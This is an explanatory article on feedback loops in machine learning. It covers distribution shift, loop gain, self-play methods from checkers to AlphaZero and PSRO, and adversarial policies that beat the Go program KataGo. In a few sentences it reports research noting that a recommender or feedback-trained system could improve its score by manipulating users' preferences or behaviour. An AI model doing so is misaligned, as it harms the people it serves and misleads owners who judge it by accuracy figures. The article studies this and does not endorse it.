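# Feedback loops in machine learning: self-play, training with humans in the loop, and models that change their own data

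## What is a feedback loop in machine learning?

In machine learning, a feedback loop occurs when a model's outputs affect the data later used to train or evaluate it. A video site recommends clips, viewers watch them, and the site's engineers train the next recommender on the viewing records. A chess program plays against itself and learns from the games. A chatbot writes text, users post it on the web, and another developer later collects those pages as training data.

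Some of these loops make a system better and others make it worse. The basic theory of machine learning gives little help in telling them apart, because it assumes that no loop exists.

### Learning from data that stay put

The simplest kind of machine learning is supervised learning. A developer collects examples that pair inputs x (a loan applicant's income and credit history) with an outcome y to predict (whether the applicant repaid). A model is a function from inputs to predictions, with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to minimize the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) uses one of the simplest losses, which is 0 when the model picks the right class and 1 when it picks the wrong one. The average of this loss over many cases is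 the error rate.

A low loss on old examples matters only if new cases resemble them. The usual assumption is that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that each data point comes independently from one fixed probability distribution, P(x, y), that gives the frequency of each combination of input and outcome. This is like drawing balls from an urn and putting each one back, where guessing the next colour doesn't change what is in the urn.

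Many real systems change the distribution their data are drawn from. The i.i.d. assumption excludes this influence in theory, but Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that it often remains in practice, for instance in online learning, where a model keeps updating as new data arrive.

Reinforcement learning differs in that the training data depend on the learner's behaviour by design. An agent acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. Training changes the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, so that it collects more reward. The actions it chooses also affect what it observes. For example, a robot that turns left sees whatever is on its left. Designers usually want the agent to steer towards situations that earn more reward.

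A control-theory textbook from Caltech defines feedback as two or more systems influencing each other. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) applies the same test to automated decisions. For example, a bank that retrains its lending model every month has a feedback loop because it sees repayments only from people it lent to, so its decisions determine what data it gets. If it somehow learned whether every applicant would have repaid, including those it turned away, its new data would not depend on its decisions. The system would then be open-loop, however often the bank retrained.

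Feedback loops in very different systems follow the same three steps. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) describes a system that produces an output, receives feedback on it, and updates before producing anything else. The feedback may be a reward, a person's preference, a laboratory measurement or the result of an automatic check.

When a system with a feedback loop gets worse, the cause may be poor training data rather than the loop. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) separates these possibilities for models that keep updating their parameters while in use. In one setup, a frozen model writes all the text and a separate learner trains on it. The text may be bad, but the learner's updates cannot affect later text. In the closed loop, the current model writes a chunk, trains on it, and writes the next chunk with the updated parameters, so an error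 in one chunk can lead to more errors in later ones.

### Four places where the loop can close

A learner can affect its own data through its opponents, its human trainers, the world it predicts, or the text and images that later models train on.

In self-play, an agent's opponents, partners or problem-setters are copies or earlier versions of itself. As the agent improves, its opponents improve too, so its later training games differ from its earlier ones.

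In human-in-the-loop training, people label, correct or rate a system's behaviour while it is learning. The system's behaviour determines what they judge, because they can only rate answers it gives. It may also change the people giving the feedback. Krueger and colleagues note that a system could improve its score by making people's preferences easier to satisfy.

A deployed predictor can also change what it predicts. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) contrasts online recommendations, which can fulfil themselves because users click on whatever ranks highly, with traffic forecasts, which can defeat themselves because drivers jam the recommended route. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses two hospital models as running examples. When one model predicts that a patient is likely to die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death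 then makes the prediction look correct in the records. When the other model flags a patient as likely to return to hospital, the flag prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, so the prediction looks wrong.

A feedback loop can involve more than one system. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues describe hidden feedback loops, in which two systems affect each other only through their effects on the world. For example, a bug in one investment firm's stock-market model may change how a rival firm's model bids, and neither firm would find the loop by inspecting its own code.

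Feedback loops can also form through publicly available text and images. Generative models add to this material, and developers collect it to train later models. The model trained on another model's output is often its successor, or a different company's product.

The four kinds of loop overlap. For example, a chatbot is in two loops at once if users both rate its answers and post them online. Pagan and colleagues divide the loops in automated decision-making more finely, according to what a decision changes. It may change who the system makes decisions about, those people's actual characteristics, their recorded characteristics, their outcomes, or which cases enter the training set. Most of these are cases of a system changing the world it predicts.

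### Shift from outside and shift from within

Distribution shift is a change in the distribution of the data a system receives. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call it dataset shift and define it as a difference in P(x, y) between training and deployment. Since P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x), either factor can change.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(y | x), stays the same. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory content may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones, changing the mix of readers its recommender serves. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same inputs lead to different outcomes. Their example is a reader who finds a fake news story more believable after seeing it, and so presumably takes more interest in such stories later.

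The type of shift affects how a developer can repair the model. After a covariate shift, the old records are still true but no longer representative, so the developer can give more weight to records of the kinds of people who have become common. A concept shift makes the old records wrong about the present.

In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside the case in which both factors change together because they considered it rarer and, at the time, too hard to solve. Feedback loops can produce this case. In a single month, a news site can drive away its moderate readers and change the minds of those who stay. The two kinds of shift also can't always be separated cleanly. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual notion of concept shift is ill-defined when the old and new data don't cover the same inputs. If a kind of reader never visited before,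 there is no earlier P(y | x) to compare with.

Distribution shift can also be classified by its source. Krueger and colleagues introduced the term auto-induced distribution shift (ADS) for shift caused by a system's own predictions or behaviour. They contrast it with the shift that occurs when a crash-prediction system is trained on summer data and then used in snow. That shift is external, because the roads would have been snowy without the system. An alarm that warns drivers of an imminent collision, however, can cause ADS. If it works, drivers brake and the predicted crashes do not happen, so the alarm changes its own data, as its makers intended.

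Even a welcome shift in the data can cause problems when a model is retrained. Suppose the makers collected records from cars with the alarm and labelled each near miss by whether a crash followed. Closing fast on a stationary lorry would look fairly safe in those records, because the alarm kept sounding and drivers kept braking. A new alarm trained on them without accounting for the old alarm's effect would sound less often.

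Definitions of ADS vary. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes it as a system altering the data distribution "in pursuit of reward", which makes a motive part of the definition. The broader sense is more useful because it leaves open whether the system has a motive. The collision alarm, for example, changes its data whether or not its training rewards this.

### Loop gain

The shift can grow with each round of retraining on altered data, as *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) warns about recommenders, but it can also fade. In the simplest cases, the outcome depends on the loop gain, g, which is the factor by which one round multiplies a deviation. A deviation of 1 becomes g after one round, g² after two and gᵗ after t.

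| Round | Gain 0.5 | Gain 1.2 | Gain −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.44 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 1.73 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 2.07 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 6.19 | 1 |

The deviation shrinks if the gain is 0.5, grows if it is 1.2, and keeps switching sign without changing size if it is −1.

Hardt's model of watch time shows where such a number might come from. A site predicts how long people will watch a clip and displays clips with high predictions more prominently, so a higher prediction increases watch time. Suppose people watch for 6 minutes on the clip's merits, plus half a minute for every minute the site predicts. A prediction of 12 is then self-consistent, since 6 + 0.5 × 12 = 12. If the site first predicts 13, people watch for 12.5 minutes. The retrained model predicts 12.5, people watch for 12.25, and the error halves with each retraining, so the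 gain is 0.5.

A traffic forecast has a gain of −1 if, for example, a forecast of 30 minutes produces a 30-minute trip and each minute below that draws in enough cars to add a minute to the trip. A forecast of 29 minutes then produces a trip of 31. The retrained model forecasts 31, and enough drivers stay away that the trip takes 29.

The engineers who retrain the model have some control over the gain, because they can add a penalty on large predictions to the loss. Hardt proves that if each predicted minute adds β minutes of watching and the penalty has strength δ, each retraining multiplies the deviation by β/(1 + δ). A penalty of 0.5 reduces a gain of 1.2 to 0.8, so a runaway loop converges. But the penalty also makes the predictions less accurate. With the same 6 minutes of merit, that loop settles at a prediction of 20 minutes while people actually watch for 30.

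A constant gain is an idealisation. Pagan and colleagues point out that saturation can stabilise a loop that would otherwise grow without limit. For example, a person's viewing time can't exceed 24 hours a day. They also distrust the labels "positive" and "negative" feedback, partly because some writers use them to mean amplifying and damping while others mean good and bad. Negative feedback can also be unstable. At a gain of −1.2, the deviation changes sign every round and still grows.

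### A loop can settle in a bad place

Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size, one of which was on average much more interested in a certain item. The recommender showed the item to anyone whose predicted interest passed a threshold. Users who did not get the recommendation left, and the chance that a newcomer belonged to a given group equalled that group's current share of the platform. After 10,000 time steps, the less interested group had fallen from 504 users to 89, where it stayed. The loop was stable by any ordinary standard, even though it had driven away most of that group. The result depends heavily on the rule about newcomers, so it is not an estimate for any real platform.

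Retraining can also settle on a bad outcome even when the predictions are accurate. Hardt's equations let the strength of the feedback differ from item to item. For example, one clip might have 6 minutes of merit and a gain of 0.5, while another has 5 minutes of merit and a gain of 0.6, perhaps because its thumbnail is catchier. Retraining brings the prediction for the first clip to 12 minutes and for the second to 12.5. Both predictions are then exactly right, but the site ranks the worse clip higher.

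Whether a loop settles and whether it settles at a good point are separate questions. A third is whether the learner scores better by changing the data, and its answer does not follow from the other two. Krueger and colleagues describe a recommender whose owners judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve by predicting better or by changing its users until they are easier to predict, and the owners cannot tell from the accuracy figure which has happened. The simulated platform's recommender drove users away even though its training, which refitted a curve to past clicks, did not reward it for doing so.

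## How does self-play let an agent produce its own training data?

Self-play is a deliberate feedback loop in which an agent trains on data from games against itself. In *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) credit it with strategies that surpass human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games, but they warn that it can also settle on poor strategies and needs a lot of computing power.

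### Why a copy makes a good opponent

An agent learns most from opponents near its own strength. The Elo system, which rates players of chess and Go, helps to explain this. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, write the chance that player v beats player w as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w))))

where f is a player's rating and α is a positive constant. A small rise in v's rating changes P by an amount proportional to P(1 − P). This is 0.25 for two equal players, but only about 0.01 for a player who already wins 99% of games, so the same improvement has about 25 times less effect on the results. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent training against a much weaker opponent therefore gets almost no signal about how to improve. A much stronger opponent causes the same problem, because the agent loses nearly every game whatever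 it does.

An agent that plays against a copy of itself always has an evenly matched opponent available. A computer can run millions of these games, whereas records of expert human games are limited.

### From checkers to Go

Arthur Samuel's checkers program, developed at IBM in the 1950s, played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its formula for scoring positions after every move, while Beta kept the same formula for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's formula. If Alpha kept losing, the program changed Alpha's formula drastically, in case it had reached a dead end. In early experiments, Samuel compared new scores with out-of-date ones, and the learning oscillated, which he likened to an electrical circuit with a long delay in its feedback loop. According to IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve*, the program had played thousands of games against itself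 by 1962, when it beat Robert Nealey, a self-described checkers master.

Thirty years later Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, trained a neural network to play backgammon. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explains that the network estimated the likely result from any position, and the program played both sides, choosing the move with the best estimate. After each move, the program adjusted the network to bring its estimate for the previous position closer to its estimate for the new one. After the last move, it used the actual result instead. Over many games, real wins and losses influenced the estimates for earlier and earlier positions.

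TD-Gammon at first played both sides at random, so its games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a normal game. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the positions of the pieces matched Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. He then added hand-designed features, so the strongest versions did not rely on self-play alone. After 1.5 million games, version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Top players also changed how they played some opening rolls after seeing the program's analysis.

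Tesauro thought this worked partly because the dice took the program into positions it would not have chosen. Without dice, he warned, a program might explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on "some horrible strategy" that works when it plays itself.

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, first learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play with only the rules of Go, including the board's symmetries. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee.

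AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so the 100–0 score does not isolate the effect of self-play. For a closer comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on expert human games. This network predicted human professionals' moves better than the self-play network did, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

### How AlphaZero turns games into training data

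AlphaZero is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Both programs repeat the same four steps.

1. A neural network with parameters θ takes a board position s and produces two outputs. One is a list of probabilities p, with one entry for each possible move. The other is a single number v, which estimates the game's result for the player whose turn it is.
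2. The program searches ahead from s before it moves. The search produces a second list of move probabilities, π, which usually favours stronger moves than p does.
3. The program picks a move using π, and then does the same for the other side until the game ends. The rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and, in AlphaZero, 0 for a draw.
4. The program trains the network on the stored triples (s, π, z), so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z. The new network then guides the next games.

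The search in the second step is Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for every move. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position, and at each point it takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + k · P(s, a) · √(total visits to s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average estimate of the positions reached so far through that move, P is the network's initial probability for it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and k controls how much the search explores. At first the search favours moves with a high P. As N grows, the second term shrinks and Q matters more. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates Q for each move along the path.

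The program then converts the visit counts into π. If three moves received 1,120, 320 and 160 of the 1,600 simulations, π would be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If a move looks good at first but loses to a reply several turns later, the search can find that reply and use its remaining simulations on other moves. In a larger version of AlphaGo Zero that trained for 40 days, the network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, while the network with search had 5,185. On this scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to win about 75% of games.

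Training minimizes the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the result. If v is 0.4 and the player wins, the term equals (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36.

The second term is the cross-entropy between the search's probabilities, π, and the network's, p. It is the negative of the sum of each entry of π times the logarithm of the matching entry of p. If π is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and p is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the term is about 0.99. Its minimum, about 0.80, occurs when p equals π. Training therefore trains the network to reproduce in one step what previously took 1,600 simulations, and the next search starts from these improved probabilities.

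The third term is the sum of the squared parameters multiplied by a small constant c, which was 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero. It discourages large parameters, which reduces the risk that the network memorizes its training games instead of learning patterns that carry over to new games.

The network influences every part of its training data except the scoring of finished games, which follows the rules. If the network overrates a position, the program will tend to steer towards it and lose, and training on those losses corrects the estimate. To save computing time, however, AlphaGo Zero resigned games that it estimated were lost, so a wrong estimate could cause a winnable game to be recorded as a loss. Silver and colleagues therefore switched off resignation in 10% of games and set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resigned games could have been won.

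The program also needed a source of randomness to replace the dice. It added random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, and for the first 30 moves it sampled from π instead of always playing the most visited move.

AlphaGo Zero used a new network to generate training games only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game match against the current best one. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, dropped this test for AlphaZero, which always generated games with its latest network. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. Most of the computing power went into producing data, with 5,000 specialized chips generating games and 64 newer ones training the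 networks.

### When beating the last opponent is not progress

Self-play relies on the assumption that a player who beats the latest version also beats the earlier ones, which is false in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the first player always plays rock, and each new player is the best response to the previous one, meaning the strategy that scores highest against it. The second player then always plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each new player beats the one before it, but the fourth is identical to the first. Like the traffic forecast with a gain of −1, the loop repeats without getting closer to a solution.

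A good strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to pick one of the three moves at random, with equal probability. If both players do this, they are in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average score against any opponent, which is zero in rock-paper-scissors.

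A strategy's exploitability is how much more an opponent could win per game, on average, by playing the best response to it than they could win against an equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, if a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, a player who always plays rock has an exploitability of 1. A player who mixes rock and paper equally has an exploitability of 0.5, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and ties the rest. A player who mixes all three moves equally has an exploitability of 0.

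Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game, under mild mathematical conditions, splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Most games have both. In the transitive part, agent v's score against agent w is the difference between their skill ratings, f(v) − f(w). In the cyclic part, each agent's scores against all the others average to zero, so an agent that beats some agents must lose to others.

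For example, suppose A beats B by 4 points, B beats C by 4, and C beats A by 1. Each agent's rating is its average score, counting a tie with itself, so A is rated 1, B is rated 0 and C is rated −1. These ratings predict that A will beat B by 1, B will beat C by 1 and A will beat C by 2. Subtracting these predictions from the actual results leaves a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by 3 points.

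The disc game is a purely cyclic example with infinitely many agents. Each agent is a point in a disc, and its score is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

Suppose each agent is a point on a disc, and agent v beats agent w if w lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from v around the centre. Suppose also that self-play produces agents at the same distance from the centre, each 60 degrees clockwise from the last. Every new agent beats the previous one, but the fourth ties with the first, and the fifth loses to the first. The agent at the centre ties with every other agent and is the equilibrium.

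Cycles like these are common in games with simultaneous moves or hidden information, such as poker and the video game StarCraft. Earlier research had led Silver and colleagues to expect oscillations in Go, but they saw none. However, other researchers later found ways to beat strong Go programs.

### Fictitious play: respond to the average

A simple fix is to train against all past opponents instead of only the latest one. In fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed around 1950, each player chooses the best response to the average of the other's past moves.

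Suppose two players both start with rock and then follow this rule, repeating their last move when two moves are equally good. They make the same choices throughout, so one set of counts describes both.

| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.3 |
| 19 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 0.21 |
| 64 | 28 | 15 | 21 | 0.11 |
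| 9,964 | 3,403 | 3,240 | 3,321 | 0.008 |

The players still cycle, but they stay on each move for longer, and each move's overall share approaches one third. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages approach a Nash equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies.

This guarantee applies to the average, not the latest player. In the last 243 of those 9,964 rounds, both players chose rock every time, and anyone who noticed could have beaten them with paper. To benefit from fictitious play, a developer has to keep the old players and choose among them at random, or train a new agent to imitate their average behaviour.

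### Policy-space response oracles: choose whom to respond to

Fictitious play gives every past opponent equal weight, including the weak ones from early in training. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which let the designer choose the weights. The method starts with a population of one policy, which plays at random. It builds a table of estimates of how each policy scores against every other, and uses the table to choose a mixture of opponents. It then trains a new policy against the mixture by reinforcement learning, adds it to the population and repeats.

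If the mixture contains only the latest policy, PSRO reduces to the naive loop that cycles in rock-paper-scissors. If the mixture weights every policy in the population equally, PSRO becomes a form of fictitious play. The mixture can also be a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player chooses a policy from the population.

With this third option, PSRO solves rock-paper-scissors quickly. If the population starts with only rock, the best response is paper. The equilibrium of the game restricted to rock and paper is to always play paper, so the next best response is scissors. With all three in the population, the equilibrium is to play each one a third of the time. No strategy can beat that mixture, so the method stops.

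The same argument works for any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. The method keeps adding strategies that beat the current mixture. It must eventually run out of them, and the mixture is then an equilibrium of the whole game. But this proof requires exact best responses, and reinforcement learning finds approximate ones, so a policy that beats the mixture may exist even if training fails to find it.

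Reaching an equilibrium can also end learning too early. In the disc game, any three agents spread evenly around the centre have an equilibrium mixture equivalent to the agent at the centre, which nobody can beat. PSRO then stops, even if all three are close to the centre and could become much better at exploiting weak opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues propose a variant that trains each useful agent only against those it already beats or ties with. This strengthens its specialty and pushes the three agents outwards. Training each agent against the one it loses to would pull all three inwards, because each would become more like its other rival.

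They tested the methods on two games about dividing limited resources. In one, Colonel Blotto, each player distributes 10 coins over 3 areas, and the higher bid wins each area. Their variant did best in both games and standard self-play did worst, but they had judged self-play by its final agent and the other methods by whole populations. When they kept all its past agents, self-play slightly outperformed both fictitious play and the equilibrium version of PSRO in Colonel Blotto, though it remained last in the other game. Some of the advantage of population methods in Colonel Blotto therefore came from keeping old agents rather than from choosing better opponents.

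### AlphaStar's league: train agents to find weaknesses

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top human rank in StarCraft II in 2019, used a related method called league training. StarCraft players cannot see most of what their opponent is doing, and a strategy that wins against one plan may lose to another. For instance, an early attack can beat a player who invests in a large economy but fail against one who builds defences.

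The league trained several kinds of agent at once and regularly added frozen copies of them to a pool of opponents. The main agents, which DeepMind wanted to make strong against everyone, played against themselves and the pool. The league matched them more often with opponents they tended to lose to. For example, if it chose opponents in proportion to the square of the agent's loss rate, an opponent that beat the agent half the time would appear 25 times as often as one that beat it a tenth of the time.

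The other agents were exploiters. Main exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents, while league exploiters looked for strategies that worked against the whole pool. When an exploiter found a weakness, a frozen copy of it stayed in the pool, so the main agents had to learn a defence and retain it. DeepMind then reset the exploiter so that it could look for another weakness.

In practice, the league improves on fictitious play by training exploiters to find weaknesses before they appear in ordinary games. But it has no comparable proof of convergence, and its main agents learn to resist only the attacks that the exploiters find. AlphaStar's agents also began by imitating human games, so the result does not show that a league could have reached the same level from random play.

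### Self-play in games in 2025 and 2026

Recent theory has shown that fictitious play can be much slower than mathematicians had hoped. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that its error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t rounds, so halving the error takes at most about four times as many rounds. Rock-paper-scissors fits this rate, and *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes that other researchers have verified it for a generalization of the game.

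The conjecture is false in general. A counterexample from 2014 depended on breaking ties in the least helpful way. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, removed this dependence with a game of 10 strategies per player that has no ties after the first step. Its error shrinks no faster than t^(−1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as many rounds. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then built a game for each whole number k from 2 upwards in which the error shrinks as t^(−1/k). With k = 10, the game has 116 strategies per player, and halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. These games are deliberate worst cases, so they don't predict how fast fictitious play converges in an ordinary game. But they mean that Robinson's proof of convergence gives a developer with a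 limited budget little assurance about the result.

Outside two-player zero-sum games, even eventual convergence is not guaranteed. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* (2024) reviews the known cases. For example, fictitious play converges when all players share the same interests, but in 1963 Lloyd Shapley found a two-player, non-zero-sum game with three actions per player in which it never converges.

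Much of the current work on PSRO tries to reduce the number of games it requires. A population of 100 policies has 4,950 different pairings, and each may take many games to estimate, on top of the games needed to train every new policy. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce the amount of play, while *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to avoid simulating the game. Needing less play would matter outside board games. Tesauro pointed out in 1995 that a backgammon program can generate unlimited experience, but a program that trades in financial markets may have only a fixed set of historical records. Language models that set and solve their own problems avoid part of this difficulty when a computer can check their answers.

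## What does self-play leave a strong agent unable to do?

An agent trained by self-play gets little practice at situations that almost never come up when it plays itself, however many games it plays. It may then do badly against an opponent who plays differently from its copies, or with a partner who doesn't share its habits.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

KataGo is a free Go program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) chose it because it was the strongest publicly available program. They trained agents, called adversaries, whose only purpose was to beat it.

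Each adversary played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Ordinary self-play uses the agent's own network for both sides, which is reasonable only when the opponent is a copy. The adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as it improved. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters, and the adversary could only make legal moves.

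The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting KataGo to end the game too early. Training this adversary took only 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers then blocked this strategy and trained a second adversary, which found an unrelated weakness in how KataGo evaluates groups of stones that form a loop. Using less than 14% of KataGo's training compute, it won more than 97% of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman. Even with 10 million simulations per move, KataGo still lost 72% of games.

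The adversaries play poor Go overall and lose to amateurs. This creates a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, because amateurs beat the adversaries, the adversaries beat KataGo, and KataGo beats even professionals. Earlier work argued that such cycles fade in games like Go as players get stronger, but Wang and colleagues found one involving a program far above human level.

The result also gives a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and the players take turns going first, an equilibrium strategy scores at least 0 on average against any opponent. An adversary that wins 97% of games scores 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94 per game, close to the maximum of 1. KataGo was therefore very far from an equilibrium strategy, even though almost nobody could beat it in ordinary play.

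The same adversary also won games against other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to copy its method without a computer's help. The weakness is therefore a general flaw in how many Go programs play, rather than a quirk in one network's parameters.

### Three defences

A beginner can learn to avoid this mistake from a short explanation, so it seemed likely that a superhuman program could too. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each defended program, since a real attacker could also adapt.

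The first defence was extra practice on known bad positions. KataGo's developer, David Wu, began this in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions that contained loops. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary never beat the defended program, but after Tseng and colleagues trained it further against that program, it won 92% of games. This extra training used 8% of the compute spent on the defence.

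The researchers also trained an adversary that found a different weakness, involving the rule against repeating an earlier position. The adversary won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network and was trained with 6% as much compute as that network. Wu added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, but the researchers trained another adversary that beat the May 2024 network.

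The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill. The method is similar to AlphaStar's league, but with only one exploiter at a time.

The final program beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds, but the ninth adversary could still beat it after training with 26% as much compute as the program's whole training. The researchers also trained an adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds, and it won 81% of games after training with less than 5% of the program's compute. Both adversaries used new variations on the loop, which human players find much alike and about equally easy to handle.

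The third defence was a different network architecture. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board mostly by combining information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule would fail on large loops. Tseng and colleagues replaced it with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained it only on its own games. They estimated that with enough search it played at the level of top humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. An adversary given extra training against it still won 78% of games. The original adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5%.

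More search usually helped the defended programs, according to win rates from Tseng and colleagues and from their summary, *Beyond the Board*. For comparison, KataGo needs only about 64 simulations per move to be superhuman.

| Defended program | Adversary | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known bad positions, December 2023 | Loop attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known bad positions, December 2023 | Same loop attack | 65,536 | 27% |
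| Known bad positions, May 2024 | Newer loop attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | Original adversary with extra training | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. At 4,096 simulations, the original adversary won 97% of games against the undefended program, while the fresh adversary won 4% against the program after the nine rounds. But the defender has to find every weakness, because an attacker can exploit any that remains. Across the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them.

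### Is self-play the cause?

Tseng and colleagues call self-play "a likely remaining candidate" for the cause of the weakness. They suggest that an agent has little reason to explore when its only opponent is equally strong and reasons the same way. It may then settle on a method of judging groups that works in its own games but fails elsewhere.

Their transformer experiment is good evidence that convolutional networks alone are not to blame, although they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. The experiment doesn't show that self-play is the cause, because the transformer program and KataGo both learned by self-play and both used a deep neural network and tree search. The researchers also acknowledge that the fault could lie with deep learning more generally.

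A more direct test would be to train two similar networks, one by self-play and the other against a varied population of opponents, and then attack both with the same budget. Tseng and colleagues suggest population methods such as PSRO as a possible remedy, but they did not run this comparison.

Architecture may also still matter. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network alternating convolutional and transformer layers loses significantly less often to the adversary that exploits loops. This is encouraging, but resisting an existing adversary is easier than resisting one that has adapted to the defence. KataGo's first defence completely resisted the existing adversary, then failed against an adapted one.

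In the nine rounds of attack and defence, KataGo learned to handle the loops it had met but failed on slightly different ones. This also counts against the simple explanation that self-play never reaches positions with such loops. If that were the only problem, thousands of games against an adversary that keeps creating them should have solved it.

Wu's explanation, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, is that self-play seldom produces loops and that what the network learns about ordinary groups doesn't carry over to loops well enough. Loops also vary in many ways, such as their size, the safety of the stones inside them and the number of free points next to each group.

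A rough calculation shows the problem. KataGo's current training run has produced about 106 million games. Suppose, for illustration, that one game in a million contains a dangerous loop and that loops differ in ten yes-or-no features. The run would then contain about 106 such games to cover 1,024 combinations, so the network would never see most of them. KataGo apparently needs many examples, whereas a player who understands the general idea doesn't need to see each combination.

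Self-play can teach an agent about a rare situation if the games start from it. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, adapted from an interview on the *All Things Go* podcast, Wu describes a famous Go problem from the early 1700s whose position is so unusual that a normally trained program is "basically hopeless" at it. He trained a version of KataGo for a week on games that all started from this position. About halfway through, it began to find moves he had not seen in any human analysis.

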